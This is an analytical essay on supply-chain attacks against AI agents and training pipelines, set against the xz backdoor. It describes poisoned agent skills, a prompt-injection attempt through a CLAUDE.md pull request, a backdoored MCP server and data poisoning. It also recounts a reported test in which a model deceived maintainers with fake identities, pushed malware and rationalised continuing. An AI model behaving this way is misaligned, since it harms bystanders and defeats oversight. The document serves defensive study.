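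In the first version of its bulletin, dated 23 July, AWS said that outside security researchers had reported the change. AWS called it an attempted modification that had not affected any end users. Two days later, the company updated the bulletin to say that the malicious code had gone out with the extension but couldn't run. AWS gives no date for the commit or the release, so the bulletin doesn't establish how long the code went unnoticed.

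This attacker did no useful work on the project first, and no maintainer chose to trust them, so the case belongs with account hijacks and break-ins to build systems. The payload was of a different kind, because the attacker tried to use an AI agent already on the victim's machine instead of supplying a complete malicious program. AWS's safeguards didn't stop the attack before release, and it failed because of the attacker's own typing error.

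### Skills from public registries

Claude Code added skills in October 2025, and within three months the two registries that Liu and colleagues studied listed 98,380 of them. The researchers searched them all for suspicious patterns, ran 4,287 candidates in isolated test environments, and confirmed 157 as malicious. The malicious skills had been available for about three months, and the registries removed them all after the researchers reported them.

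ClawHub, the skills marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, had a much worse start. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. The attackers signed up in late January 2026, and the security company Koi named their campaign within days, on 1 February. Koi (2026) had audited all 2,857 skills then on the site and judged 341 malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700. VPNCentral gives a higher figure of 1,184, which researchers linked to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677.

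Most of the skills in that campaign contained instructions to install an extra program that the skills supposedly needed. The program was ordinary malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other private data.

Liu and colleagues found a similar balance. They counted 632 harmful elements in the 157 skills, 84.2 percent of them in the plain-language instruction files. Yet 110 of the skills were built mainly to download more code and steal data, while only 16 mainly tried to take control of the agent by overriding its other instructions.

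Two skills found later on ClawHub come closer to changing only the agent's behavior. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the marketplace between February and May 2026. One skill offered to compare banks, brokerages and cryptocurrency exchanges, but made the agent recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. Unit 42 points out that the agent fetched the product list from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations without changing the installed skill. The second skill made agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in a scheme that let the operator buy a new token first, at the lowest price.

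A user of the first skill would have seen what looked like ordinary financial advice. People noticed Grok's odd replies within hours, but a slight preference for one bank over another gives a user little reason to complain. Unit 42 reported both skills and three others, and OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

By that time ClawHub was scanning new skills with two automated systems, and all five had got past them. *MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar result from a wider search. Its detector flagged 620 skills across seven registries, and two researchers checked them by hand and confirmed that 400 were malicious. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already claimed to run security checks.

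Estimates of how common malicious skills are vary widely. The 157 that Liu and colleagues confirmed make up 0.16 percent of the skills in their study, while Koi's first audit found about 12 percent. The two studies covered different registries, and Koi audited ClawHub during a campaign. Liu and colleagues also confirmed a skill as malicious only if it misbehaved in a test lasting up to a minute, and they regard their count as a minimum. In the summer of 2026, Pandey and colleagues flagged 338 of their 6,309 skills, or 5.4 percent, as malicious or suspicious. An AI model made these judgments, and about a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools, which also have legitimate uses.

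These attacks take almost no patience. One publisher accounted for 85 of Liu's 157 skills, using the same template to imitate a different brand each time. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, describes attackers who upload many at a time and republish the same skill under new names. They publish their own skills without asking a maintainer for anything and hope that someone installs one before the registry removes it, much as attackers do with look-alike packages on npm.

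### The attempt on a CLAUDE.md file

An outsider can also try to change an established project's agent instructions by opening a pull request. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes how a GitHub account of the same name tried this with the project ambient-code/platform on 28 February 2026. The account presented itself as an autonomous AI agent doing security research.

The project used Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. hackerbot-claw proposed replacing 109 lines of the project's CLAUDE.md file with instructions for the reviewer to deface the project's front page, commit the change and post a false approval. The review job fetched hackerbot-claw's version of the files before starting the reviewer, which then loaded the altered CLAUDE.md as the project's own guidance. The job also ran with permission to write to the repository, a setup that Anthropic warns against in its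 documentation.

The reviewer recognized the attack anyway, refused to follow the instructions, and put a warning to the maintainers at the top of its review. hackerbot-claw then opened a second pull request that presented similar instructions as routine review policy. The reviewer refused again, in a review that took 89 seconds. It caught both attempts on first review, and neither affected the project.

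Besides relying on the reviewer's judgment, the job limited the reviewer to a few commands for reading pull requests and issues and for posting comments, so it couldn't have changed any files even if it had been deceived. It could still have posted the false approval, and a maintainer in a hurry might have believed it.

Sharma works for StepSecurity, which sells protection for automated build systems, and his report is the main evidence for the refusals. He cites the job's logs and the reviewer's recorded reasoning. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, independently confirms that the same account attacked one of its repositories a day earlier, and its own detection tool raised an alert within seconds. That attack used a different method, so Datadog's report is evidence that the campaign happened but does not confirm the details of the CLAUDE.md attempt.

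The account was eight days old, according to the creation date Pillar Security gives, and had built no trust. Its requests were also crude. The reviewer's success is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a respected contributor proposed a small, plausible edit to a rule file. If an edit from the account had been merged, every later Claude Code session in the project would have loaded it.

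### Is postmark-mcp the nearest match to xz?

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm. It let AI assistants send email through Postmark, and early versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to an address outside the user's control.

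Koi discovered the change when its automated scanner flagged the new version. According to Koi, the publisher was a software engineer who used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The publisher had released 15 clean versions, and developers were recommending the tool to their teams. Koi contacted the publisher and got no answer, but the package soon disappeared from npm. Copies already installed kept forwarding mail.

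The dates suggest that the postmark-mcp attack developed much faster than the xz attack, although accounts of both describe good releases, growing trust and then a poisoned update from the same maintainer. Koi encourages the comparison by warning that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September and the last to 17 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* also dates the malicious version to 17 September. All the clean versions therefore came out within about two days. The package was gone by 25 September, roughly eight days after the backdoor appeared.

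Nobody has established how much mail the publisher collected. Koi estimated that 300 organizations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day through the tool, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Some npm downloads come from automated systems, so the number of victims could be far smaller.

The publisher gained its authority by registering an unused name. Postmark says it had no involvement in the package and had never published its own MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the publisher copied the code from Postmark's public repository. The publisher controlled the package from its first day, so no maintainer handed it over. Users got a convenient way to install a working tool, but Postmark's developers had done most of the work.

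The publisher's original intent is also uncertain. Postmark describes a malicious actor who deliberately built trust before adding the backdoor. Koi wonders whether an honest developer ran into money trouble or gave in to temptation. A plan from the outset seems more likely because the backdoor came only two days after the first version, but the publisher has never given an explanation.

Postmark-mcp therefore clearly meets one of the four conditions for a long-term takeover, the attack on users, and probably meets a second, the hidden aim. It fails the two that made xz so hard to prevent, because no one in charge gave the publisher authority and the publisher didn't earn it through real work on the project. The event-stream attack is a closer match to xz, because Dominic Tarr gave a stranger control.

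The postmark-mcp backdoor was also much easier to find than the one in xz. It was one readable line in the published package, and a program that compares versions for new behavior could detect it.

Moreover, Snyk notes that the attacker put the postmark-mcp backdoor in the tool's code and left its prompts alone. The assistant asked the tool to send an email, as it always had, and the tool secretly sent an extra copy. The email skill that Liu and colleagues found was designed to achieve the same result by persuading the agent. Because the agent's behavior stayed the same in the postmark-mcp case, it is evidence about malicious code in AI tools, not about behavior change.

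Among attacks on AI agents and their tools, postmark-mcp is the closest match to xz in its sequence of events, and the Grok incident is closer in the kind of access involved, but neither is a close match overall. No one is publicly known to have earned control of an established system prompt, rule file, skill or tool description through useful work and then turned it against the people who relied on it. Attackers have had little need to do this, since a GitHub account just over a week old was enough to publish on ClawHub in early 2026.

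## AI agents as contributors

Taking over a project by gaining its maintainers' trust used to require years of a skilled person's time. Almost all of Jia Tan's work on xz was genuine, and someone competent had to do it. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) points out that projects have some protection against attackers because trust is slow to build.

An AI agent can fix bugs, write documentation, answer messages and post under several names, all for the cost of the computing it uses. If agents could do most of what Jia Tan did, the attacker's main expense would fall sharply, even if the attack still took years. The best public evidence on this comes from a government test in which agents targeted real people.

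### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into computers. In one kind of test, an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In July 2026 AISI tested seven models on two such networks, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

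Many of the 17 actions belong to a single chain of events, so counting runs gives a better comparison. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The comparison is still rough because, as The Hacker News notes, AISI has not established that it tested the two models under the same conditions.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and concluded that it could get in by tampering with software the machine downloaded. It searched GitHub for projects related to the exercise's theme and chose one whose developers were not involved in the test. It opened a pull request that combined a working bug fix with malware. If the maintainer had merged it, the malware would have reached people developing the software and, after the next release, people who installed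 it.

The agent researched the project's maintainers and emailed them while posing as a human user. It also created other identities to support the change, much as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens had pressed Collin to give Jia Tan more authority.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the attempt by chance. The project was called myNetwork, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. AISI says a member of the public opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment built for that purpose. Demir posted a warning on the project's page, and two other users replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong. In a Reuters interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), he said he had thought his opponent was human "because it was clearly lying to me". He learned that it was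 an AI agent when AISI contacted him.

The maintainer refused the change and closed the pull request. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent had called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and then tried to add malicious code again. The agent spent 34 hours on the attempt and was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its token budget.

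Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages explained how to reuse accounts and files the agent had left behind, and later agents found and used them. A false identity could therefore outlast the run that created it, although all of this happened within four days.

### What the test conditions explain

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so none of them had to escape from the test environment. It had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests so it could measure the models' full abilities. The public can't use the models in this configuration.

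Some of the instructions also wrongly told the agent that the intended route to the data was off limits, which made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed within the rules. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive solutions. But agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too, so the error is only part of the explanation. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models trained to behave well.

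AISI's security staff discovered the activity on 28 July, when their general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the evaluation itself closely enough to intervene earlier. AISI found no resulting harm and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind.

AISI warns that it saw a few events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely the behavior is elsewhere. It also says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Demir's role supports this because, like Freund with xz, he had no responsibility for the project and wasn't looking for an attack on it.

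### Was it a misunderstanding?

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were simulated parts of the exercise. If the agent attacked because it mistakenly believed this, accurate information should have stopped it. AISI and Anthropic each tested this explanation and published their results on 23 October 2026.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious pull request, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation with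 no internet access.

Mythos 5 went on with the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. "Attack" here includes preparing a harmful action as well as carrying one out. When the researchers asked the model directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to say more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they added a section telling the model not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

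Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited the project's CLAUDE.md file, although many human programmers keep one. In 12 percent, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fictional world, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have supported either conclusion.

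Järviniemi and colleagues therefore suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion makes it acceptable to continue the task. They suggest that training may have favored this by rewarding completed tasks, but they have no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect. They also rely heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which may not reflect the causes of its behavior.

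Anthropic replayed the run from several points, also without internet access, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports the results. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13 percent. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent if the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic tentatively calls this "momentum".

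The two sets of experiments intervened at different points, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether information helps. AISI added its clarifications when the agent already had a plan and was about to submit the code. Anthropic's most effective edit came earlier and added the thought of harm to the model's own reasoning. So a false belief may have helped start the attack, but it doesn't explain why the attack continued after the correction.

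In an earlier assessment, Anthropic examined four other incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. In those tests, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude therefore had a better excuse than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test, where Mythos 5 based much of its case for being in a simulation on its own faulty inferences. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that Anthropic calls the AISI incident "a serious failure of alignment".

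### Other models, and models that recognize a test

AISI also built 100 simulated security challenges to see whether other models would attack uninvolved software projects. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Four other models did so in at most 1 percent of runs. The scenarios were designed to invite this behavior, so the rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

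The results for GPT-6 Astra are hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that its tool responses were fabricated. AISI still counts its attacks as violations because the instructions didn't permit them even in a simulation.

Anthropic's newer models did much better, beginning the original attack in 0 to 13 percent of Anthropic's replays. The company suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI is less sure, because the newer models also wrote more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended and respect limits). A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test might behave differently on a real project. Mythos 5, however, raised the possibility of such a test in only 2 percent of runs.

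The models also refrained from attacking for different reasons. Newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. A low attack rate is less reassuring in the second group, because the obstacles may not stop a more capable model.

AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so both had a stake in the findings. They shared results with each other while they worked. AISI is giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent review.

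### Accounts that build a record

The agent in AISI's test had no history with the project it attacked, but months earlier another AI-run account had begun to build a history of contributions. The account, a GitHub profile called Kai Gritun, appeared on 1 February 2026. Within days it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, and 22 of the projects had accepted its work, for a total of 23 commits. Nx, a widely used development tool, and a software kit from the internet company Cloudflare were among the projects that had accepted or were considering its changes.

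Jia Tan waited more than three months for a first merged commit, then almost eleven more months before merging changes directly. Kai Gritun had only about one commit per project, and CSO Online doesn't report that any project gave the account commit access.

The changes were harmless and had passed human review, but the account only partly disclosed that it was an AI. It emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains a JavaScript database called PouchDB, introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to help. Its GitHub profile didn't mention this, so maintainers who saw only the pull requests weren't told they were dealing with an AI. This omission was less serious than Mythos 5's conduct, which included posing as a human user and inventing supporters.

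Lawson works for Socket, which sells protection against supply chain attacks. Socket called the account's activity "reputation farming", meaning that it contributed in order to look trustworthy. The account also advertised paid help with the OpenClaw agent, so the reputation may simply have been a way to find customers. Socket argues that the motive matters less than the speed, because someone with worse intentions could gain trust in the same way.

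Some AI projects contact maintainers openly. In December 2025, AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents, sent unsolicited "acts of kindness" to prominent open-source developers. Willison (2026) considers these messages a waste of the recipients' time, but much less serious than an incident in February 2026, when an agent publicly attacked a maintainer's reputation to get its pull request accepted. It isn't clear how independently that agent acted, since, as Willison points out, a person can easily tell a bot to do this while staying in full control.

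Whether a person chose the tactic makes little difference to the maintainer under pressure. But if a person directed every step of an incident, it provides little evidence about whether software could maintain a false identity for months by itself.

### Human review when AI writes most of the code

Companies that build AI systems now routinely use AI-written code. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 percent of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

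These figures cover who wrote the code, not how carefully anyone read it. But if colleagues still read every line of one another's changes, each would have to read roughly 45 times as much as before. Nobody can do that with the same care, so people must be reading some changes faster or leaving more checking to tests and other software, including AI reviewers.

The number of pull requests is a problem elsewhere too. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report that Datadog receives nearly 10,000 a week from employees and outsiders. Spending ten minutes on each would require about 40 full-time workers.

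Anthropic's code contributions differ from a stranger's pull request because the company runs the model and employs the engineers who direct it, so it knows whom to ask about a suspicious change. The figures aren't evidence that anyone has gotten a malicious change past those engineers. They do mean that a person is less likely to have read any particular line closely, and close reading wasn't enough to protect xz even when Collin had far less to read.

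Mythos 5 argued that the maintainer of the project it attacked was simulated, partly because pull requests there opened and merged within about a minute. Järviniemi and colleagues answer that this is typical of a human working with AI agents. A minute leaves little time for reading, yet the project rejected the agent's malicious pull request. Maintainers may now be saving their scrutiny for strangers, which would help against an attack like this one but do little against a contributor who has already earned their trust.

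### Hours of pressure and years of trust

Mythos 5 showed that an agent can perform several parts of a long con. It wrote a working bug fix, studied the people in charge, answered objections and used more than one identity in the same discussion. Demir was suspicious enough to test the code but still thought he was arguing with a human.

The agent never earned any trust. It put malware in its pull request from the start, whereas Jia Tan's early patches seem to have contained nothing malicious for a careful reader to find. No maintainer gave the agent authority over the project. The attempt therefore doesn't meet the conditions that distinguish a long-term takeover from other attacks, and is most like a stranger submitting a bad change and arguing for it.

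Mythos 5's persistence isn't good evidence of patience. Jia Tan did useful work for about two years before adding the backdoor, and mostly left the complaining to others. Mythos 5 kept pushing after someone had exposed it, which could only make the maintainer more suspicious. A long-term takeover depends on holding back, but Anthropic found that the model rarely stopped once an attack was under way, which suggests it has trouble changing course.

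An AI agent that maintains an identity for years also needs a reliable memory. Mythos 5 worked from summaries of its earlier activity that described real people as simulated, and an early error like this could affect everything that followed. A human operator could correct such errors and decide when to wait, which would still take much less work than doing all of the programming and correspondence by hand.

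Kai Gritun's case is better evidence that an AI agent can do useful work, because real maintainers accepted its contributions. But it covers only a few days, and the agent is not known to have been given any authority. No AI agent is publicly known to have earned control of a project through months of contributions and then used it against the project's users. The 2026 cases make a cheaper takeover of this kind plausible, but they don't show that one would succeed. They also weaken the argument for relying on elapsed time. A newcomer would still need six months to satisfy a six-month waiting rule, but an attacker might no longer have to pay a programmer for that time.

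## Whether the xz case carries over to AI pipelines

Nobody has publicly documented a long con that changed how an AI system behaves, so anyone who expects one has to argue from xz. The argument needs five premises:

1. AI pipelines rely on shared parts that a few people keep.
2. Someone can earn authority over those parts by useful work alone.
3. Whoever holds that authority could make a behavior change that reviewers would accept.
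4. The change would survive into systems that people use.
5. Some adversary would find the result worth years of waiting.

All five conditions have to hold for the same part of a pipeline, but the evidence for them often comes from different parts. For example, experiments with web text suggest that a planted behavior can last, but publishing a web page doesn't require a maintainer's trust.

### How few people keep the parts that matter

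AI pipelines clearly depend on outsiders. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, describes organizations' growing reliance on libraries, cloud services and models they don't control. In its survey of just 18 people, 78 percent said their organization had only a limited or partial view of its AI supply chain. In the 48 projects Cesarano and Monperrus chose, general infrastructure, such as monitoring tools and software for running containers, accounts for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code. One compromised component in that infrastructure could reach every stage from data collection to the finished product.

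An attacker who took over a monitoring tool could use it to run malicious code, which isn't the same as changing how a model tends to behave. Organizations maintain many of the parts that shape that behavior. Cen and colleagues look for chokepoints among companies and institutions, and a stranger can't become co-maintainer of a company by being helpful, as Jia Tan did with xz.

However, small groups maintain some of the components that shape model behavior, such as the Inspect package and datasets on Hugging Face. The premise therefore applies to a fairly short list of datasets, harnesses and instruction files, not to the thousands of packages usually cited as examples.

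### Whether useful work is enough

Jia Tan's promotion is the best evidence that useful work can earn authority. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), a summary of an industry meeting, attributes the attack to the library having only one main maintainer, whose trust was easy to gain, but gaining it took more than a year of patches. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) gives xz the maximum score for how heavily important Debian packages depend on it, and finds weak barriers to gaining privileges and inconsistent review. These scores fit the case, but they were assigned after the attack was known, so they don't show that anyone could have predicted it.

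In Bansal and Scott's *The 5×5—The XZ backdoor* (2024), five open-source security experts answer questions about the attack. One of them, Stewart Scott of the Atlantic Council think tank, points out that overworked maintainers have little time to vet newcomers and good reason to accept their help.

Policy researchers Banerjee and Aarne (2026) raise the main objection in *AI Integrity*, which divides data poisoning by the access it requires. Outsiders can try to poison public pretraining data, while poisoning post-training data generally takes an insider. Neither route looks much like xz, where a stranger became an insider by sending patches. Christopher Robinson of Intel, another of the five experts, notes that companies can run background checks and monitor their staff, which open-source communities wouldn't accept. An infiltrator at an AI company would have to pass those checks as well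 as do good work.

Some post-training data is public, though, including Anthropic's preference dataset. Outsiders can also contribute to harnesses and project rule files. Where maintainers have restricted access, as at Inspect Evals, a record of good work is a plausible way to get approval. So the premise holds for public curated datasets, evaluation software and shared rule files, but not for much of the data that companies use to turn a model into a product.

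### Reviewing code and reviewing behavior

A maintainer with the authority to make a change still has to get it past other people, or at least keep them from noticing it afterward. How hard this is depends on what is being changed.

| Changed material | Can a reader see the change? | Can a test show it? | Can anyone trace it to its author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | Yes, if someone reads it | Often, but not reliably | To an account |
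| Training data | The entries, but not always their effect | General shifts, yes; conditional behavior, rarely | Seldom |
| Evaluation software | Yes, if someone reads it | Yes, by comparison with another harness | To an account |
| Agent instructions | Yes | Obvious effects, yes; slight ones, rarely | To an account, if the file has a history |

Code review is weaker in practice than it sounds. One participant in the government meeting that Hamer and colleagues summarized said nobody is really reviewing open-source code. Participants also found intent hard to judge, because someone who submits a harmful commit can call it a mistake. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-03*, some companies now assume any commit could be malicious, whoever wrote it.

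A reader who takes the trouble can work out what code does, but nobody can do that with a model's weights. Training data falls in between. A reviewer can read every entry, but in the experiments by Cloud's and Draganov's teams, the entries looked harmless and still changed the models.

Tests can also miss tampering. When ordinary software breaks, it tends to produce an error message, while an AI system keeps running and returns plausible answers. Cesarano and Monperrus mention a widely cited test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, with no public list of changes to explain the drop. Nothing suggests sabotage, but if accidental changes can be that large, a deliberate one could be hard to distinguish from them.

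Conditional behavior is the hardest kind to test for. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that people can already train models to secretly serve someone's interests and still pass audits that look only at the models' answers.

The xz backdoor was also conditional, but Freund could trace its extra processor use to a particular piece of code and analyze it. An investigator with a suspicious model has no such code to examine, and Banerjee and Aarne consider the methods for finding malicious patterns in weights underdeveloped.

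The two kinds of review differ most in how easily a change can be traced. A code repository records which account made each commit. In the xz case, that record led to Jia Tan's account, though not to a person. When a model's behavior shifts, investigators may not know which part of the system changed. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a service whose answers get worse during two weeks in which its document index, safety filter and system prompt all changed. Unless the service recorded which versions produced each answer, its operators can't tell which change was responsible.

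Tracing bad data forward to the models trained on it is just as difficult. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. No software connected the dataset to those models, so nobody could list them all.

The best objection to this premise is that the same opacity also limits the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne describe poisoning public pretraining data as "spray and pray". Even someone who controlled the data couldn't count on the result, which varied widely between models in Draganov's experiments. A maintainer could reduce this uncertainty by testing changes on small models first, as honest dataset developers do, but couldn't be sure the result would carry over to someone else's large model.

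On balance, reviewers are more likely to accept a harmful change to training data than to code. Agent instructions are short and written for people to read, so reviewers are less likely to accept a harmful change to them than to code.

### Whether the change would last

Jia Tan's code began working as soon as someone installed an affected package. A behavior planted in training data takes effect only if it survives filtering and further training, and if the developer then keeps using the resulting model.

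Filtering removes most of what strangers contribute, including most of the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf's team tried this, rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the claims that favored one company over another. A dataset's maintainer would face fewer obstacles because they choose the filters, although a company that downloads the dataset may apply its own.

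Researchers disagree about whether later training removes planted behaviors, partly because they planted different things. Graf planted a general preference for one company, which largely disappeared from the larger models. Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 documents could plant a simple conditional behavior, suggest that enough clean training may remove such behaviors in certain settings. Hu and colleagues saw no sign of such removal. In their largest agent, the planted behavior was about as strong after the third round of clean post-training as after the first.

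Hu's result is the better guide to conditional behavior because it comes from a complete training process. However, the planted action was always the same command, and the researchers don't know whether something subtler, such as adding tailored flaws to a program, would last equally well. They also don't know what happens in midtraining, a phase that many developers now put between pretraining and post-training to emphasize high-quality data.

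One case has been reported outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public GitHub repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then get around the model's safety limits. This supports the claim that a change can survive into a released system, but it also weakens the analogy with xz, because Pliny did not need a position in anyone's project.

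Developers replace their models often, and a planted behavior disappears with the old model unless they train the next one on the same data. Replacement may be only a temporary setback for an attacker who controls a dataset that developers keep reusing, but it could end the attack for someone whose data happened to be included in a single web crawl.

A company that made a private copy of a dataset or harness before an attacker changed it is safe from the change, but one that made its copy afterward keeps the altered version even when the public one has been repaired. Cursor was similarly still running old copies of SWE-bench months after the benchmark's developers had corrected theirs. An attacker can't know in advance which companies will update and when.

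The premise is therefore plausible for conditional behavior in training data but doubtful for a general shift in a model's preferences. An altered instruction lasts until someone notices the change and restores the old text.

### Patient attacks and quick ones

An attacker would also have to want this badly enough to wait. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, because they have money, skill and a record of sabotaging nuclear programs and industrial control systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely and cybercriminals as less likely, since criminals can earn more from ransomware or stolen data with less technical effort.

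A few people believe that states already have contributors in place. Defense One (2025) reports that the company Strider claims China and Russia are exploiting open source and that individuals are "lying in wait". Strider did not say how it linked particular contributors to their employers, so outsiders can't check the claim.

The rival view is that stealing an account takes less time and fewer resources than a long-term takeover. Much of the evidence comes from Google's security staff. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026) reports that attacks on open-source packages typically take "significantly less planning and resources" than break-ins at software vendors. The paper doesn't compare account hijacks with long-term takeovers, but its point applies even more strongly to that comparison. The attackers who hijacked Axios, a package with more than 100 million weekly downloads,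 prepared for about two weeks. In another case, North Korean hackers reportedly deceived a single developer, used the developer's machine to alter a company's software, and stole cryptocurrency worth an estimated $1.4 billion. Two more years of contributing bug fixes would probably have gained these attackers little.

Vanderlee and Carrera also give two contrasting indications of how common supply chain attacks are. Google assesses with high confidence that manipulation of source code or update channels "remains rare" outside the open-source ecosystem. It identified a handful of such cases in 2025 and early 2026, mostly espionage against a deliberately small number of targets. By contrast, the Open Source Security Foundation's count of malicious open-source packages rose by 1,444 percent from 2024 to 2025.

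Together, the two sources suggest that most attackers go where access is quick, but neither measures long-term maintainer takeovers. The first excludes open-source projects like xz. The second counts packages, and one person can publish hundreds of them in a day without earning anyone's trust. Better scanning would also raise that count even if attackers did nothing new.

Defenders of the patient view can reply that quick attacks don't last. Vanderlee and Carrera describe open-source compromises as "noisy", and npm removed the malicious Axios versions within about three hours. That is long enough to steal passwords but much too short to influence a dataset that a developer may not download for months. The real owner of a hijacked account would also probably reverse the change. An attacker with a maintainer's trust has time, and can explain away problems as Jia Tan did with the Valgrind errors.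 An attacker who earns that trust through useful work also avoids using up undisclosed software flaws, which Banerjee and Aarne list among the resources that even states have in limited supply.

Yet attackers can stay hidden for months without doing any useful work. According to Google, from June to December 2025 a group controlled the hosting that served updates for the text editor Notepad++. A state that wanted lasting access to training data could also break in or recruit an employee. A long-term maintainer takeover makes sense mainly for an adversary who needs a long-lived change in a public project and has no easier way in.

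Fiona Krakenbürger of the Sovereign Tech Fund, which funds work on open-source infrastructure, notes in Bansal and Scott that the xz attacker put in a great deal of effort and still failed. Robinson expects the same method to be much less successful in future, now that projects know about it. However, AI agents like the one in the July 2026 incident might reduce the effort attackers spend while waiting.

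### What one confirmed case can support

The xz attack shows that someone can get a backdoor into important software by spending years earning its maintainers' trust. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because successful attacks may go undetected.

In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, Schneier (2024) doesn't believe xz was the only attempt and, given how lucky the discovery was, thinks similar operations have succeeded before. Krakenbürger thinks similar attacks either have happened or will happen, and Scott says everyone should worry that some have gone unnoticed. None of them can name a hidden case, because it would have to be discovered first.

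One known case is weak evidence of how many long-term takeovers have occurred. Suppose that each takeover has a one in ten chance of being discovered, independently of the others. The total that best fits one known case is then about ten, which would produce exactly one discovery 39 percent of the time. But three takeovers would produce exactly one discovery 24 percent of the time, and thirty would do so 14 percent of the time. If the chance of discovery were one in two, the best-fitting total would be only one or two. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery or can work it out from one lucky find.

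The lack of other cases would mean more if people had searched thoroughly. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had tried to search other projects automatically for behavior like Jia Tan's. People became more alert after the disclosure, and the approaches to JavaScript projects came to light within weeks. Scott thinks this was probably because analysts had learned what to look for, not because new attackers were copying xz.

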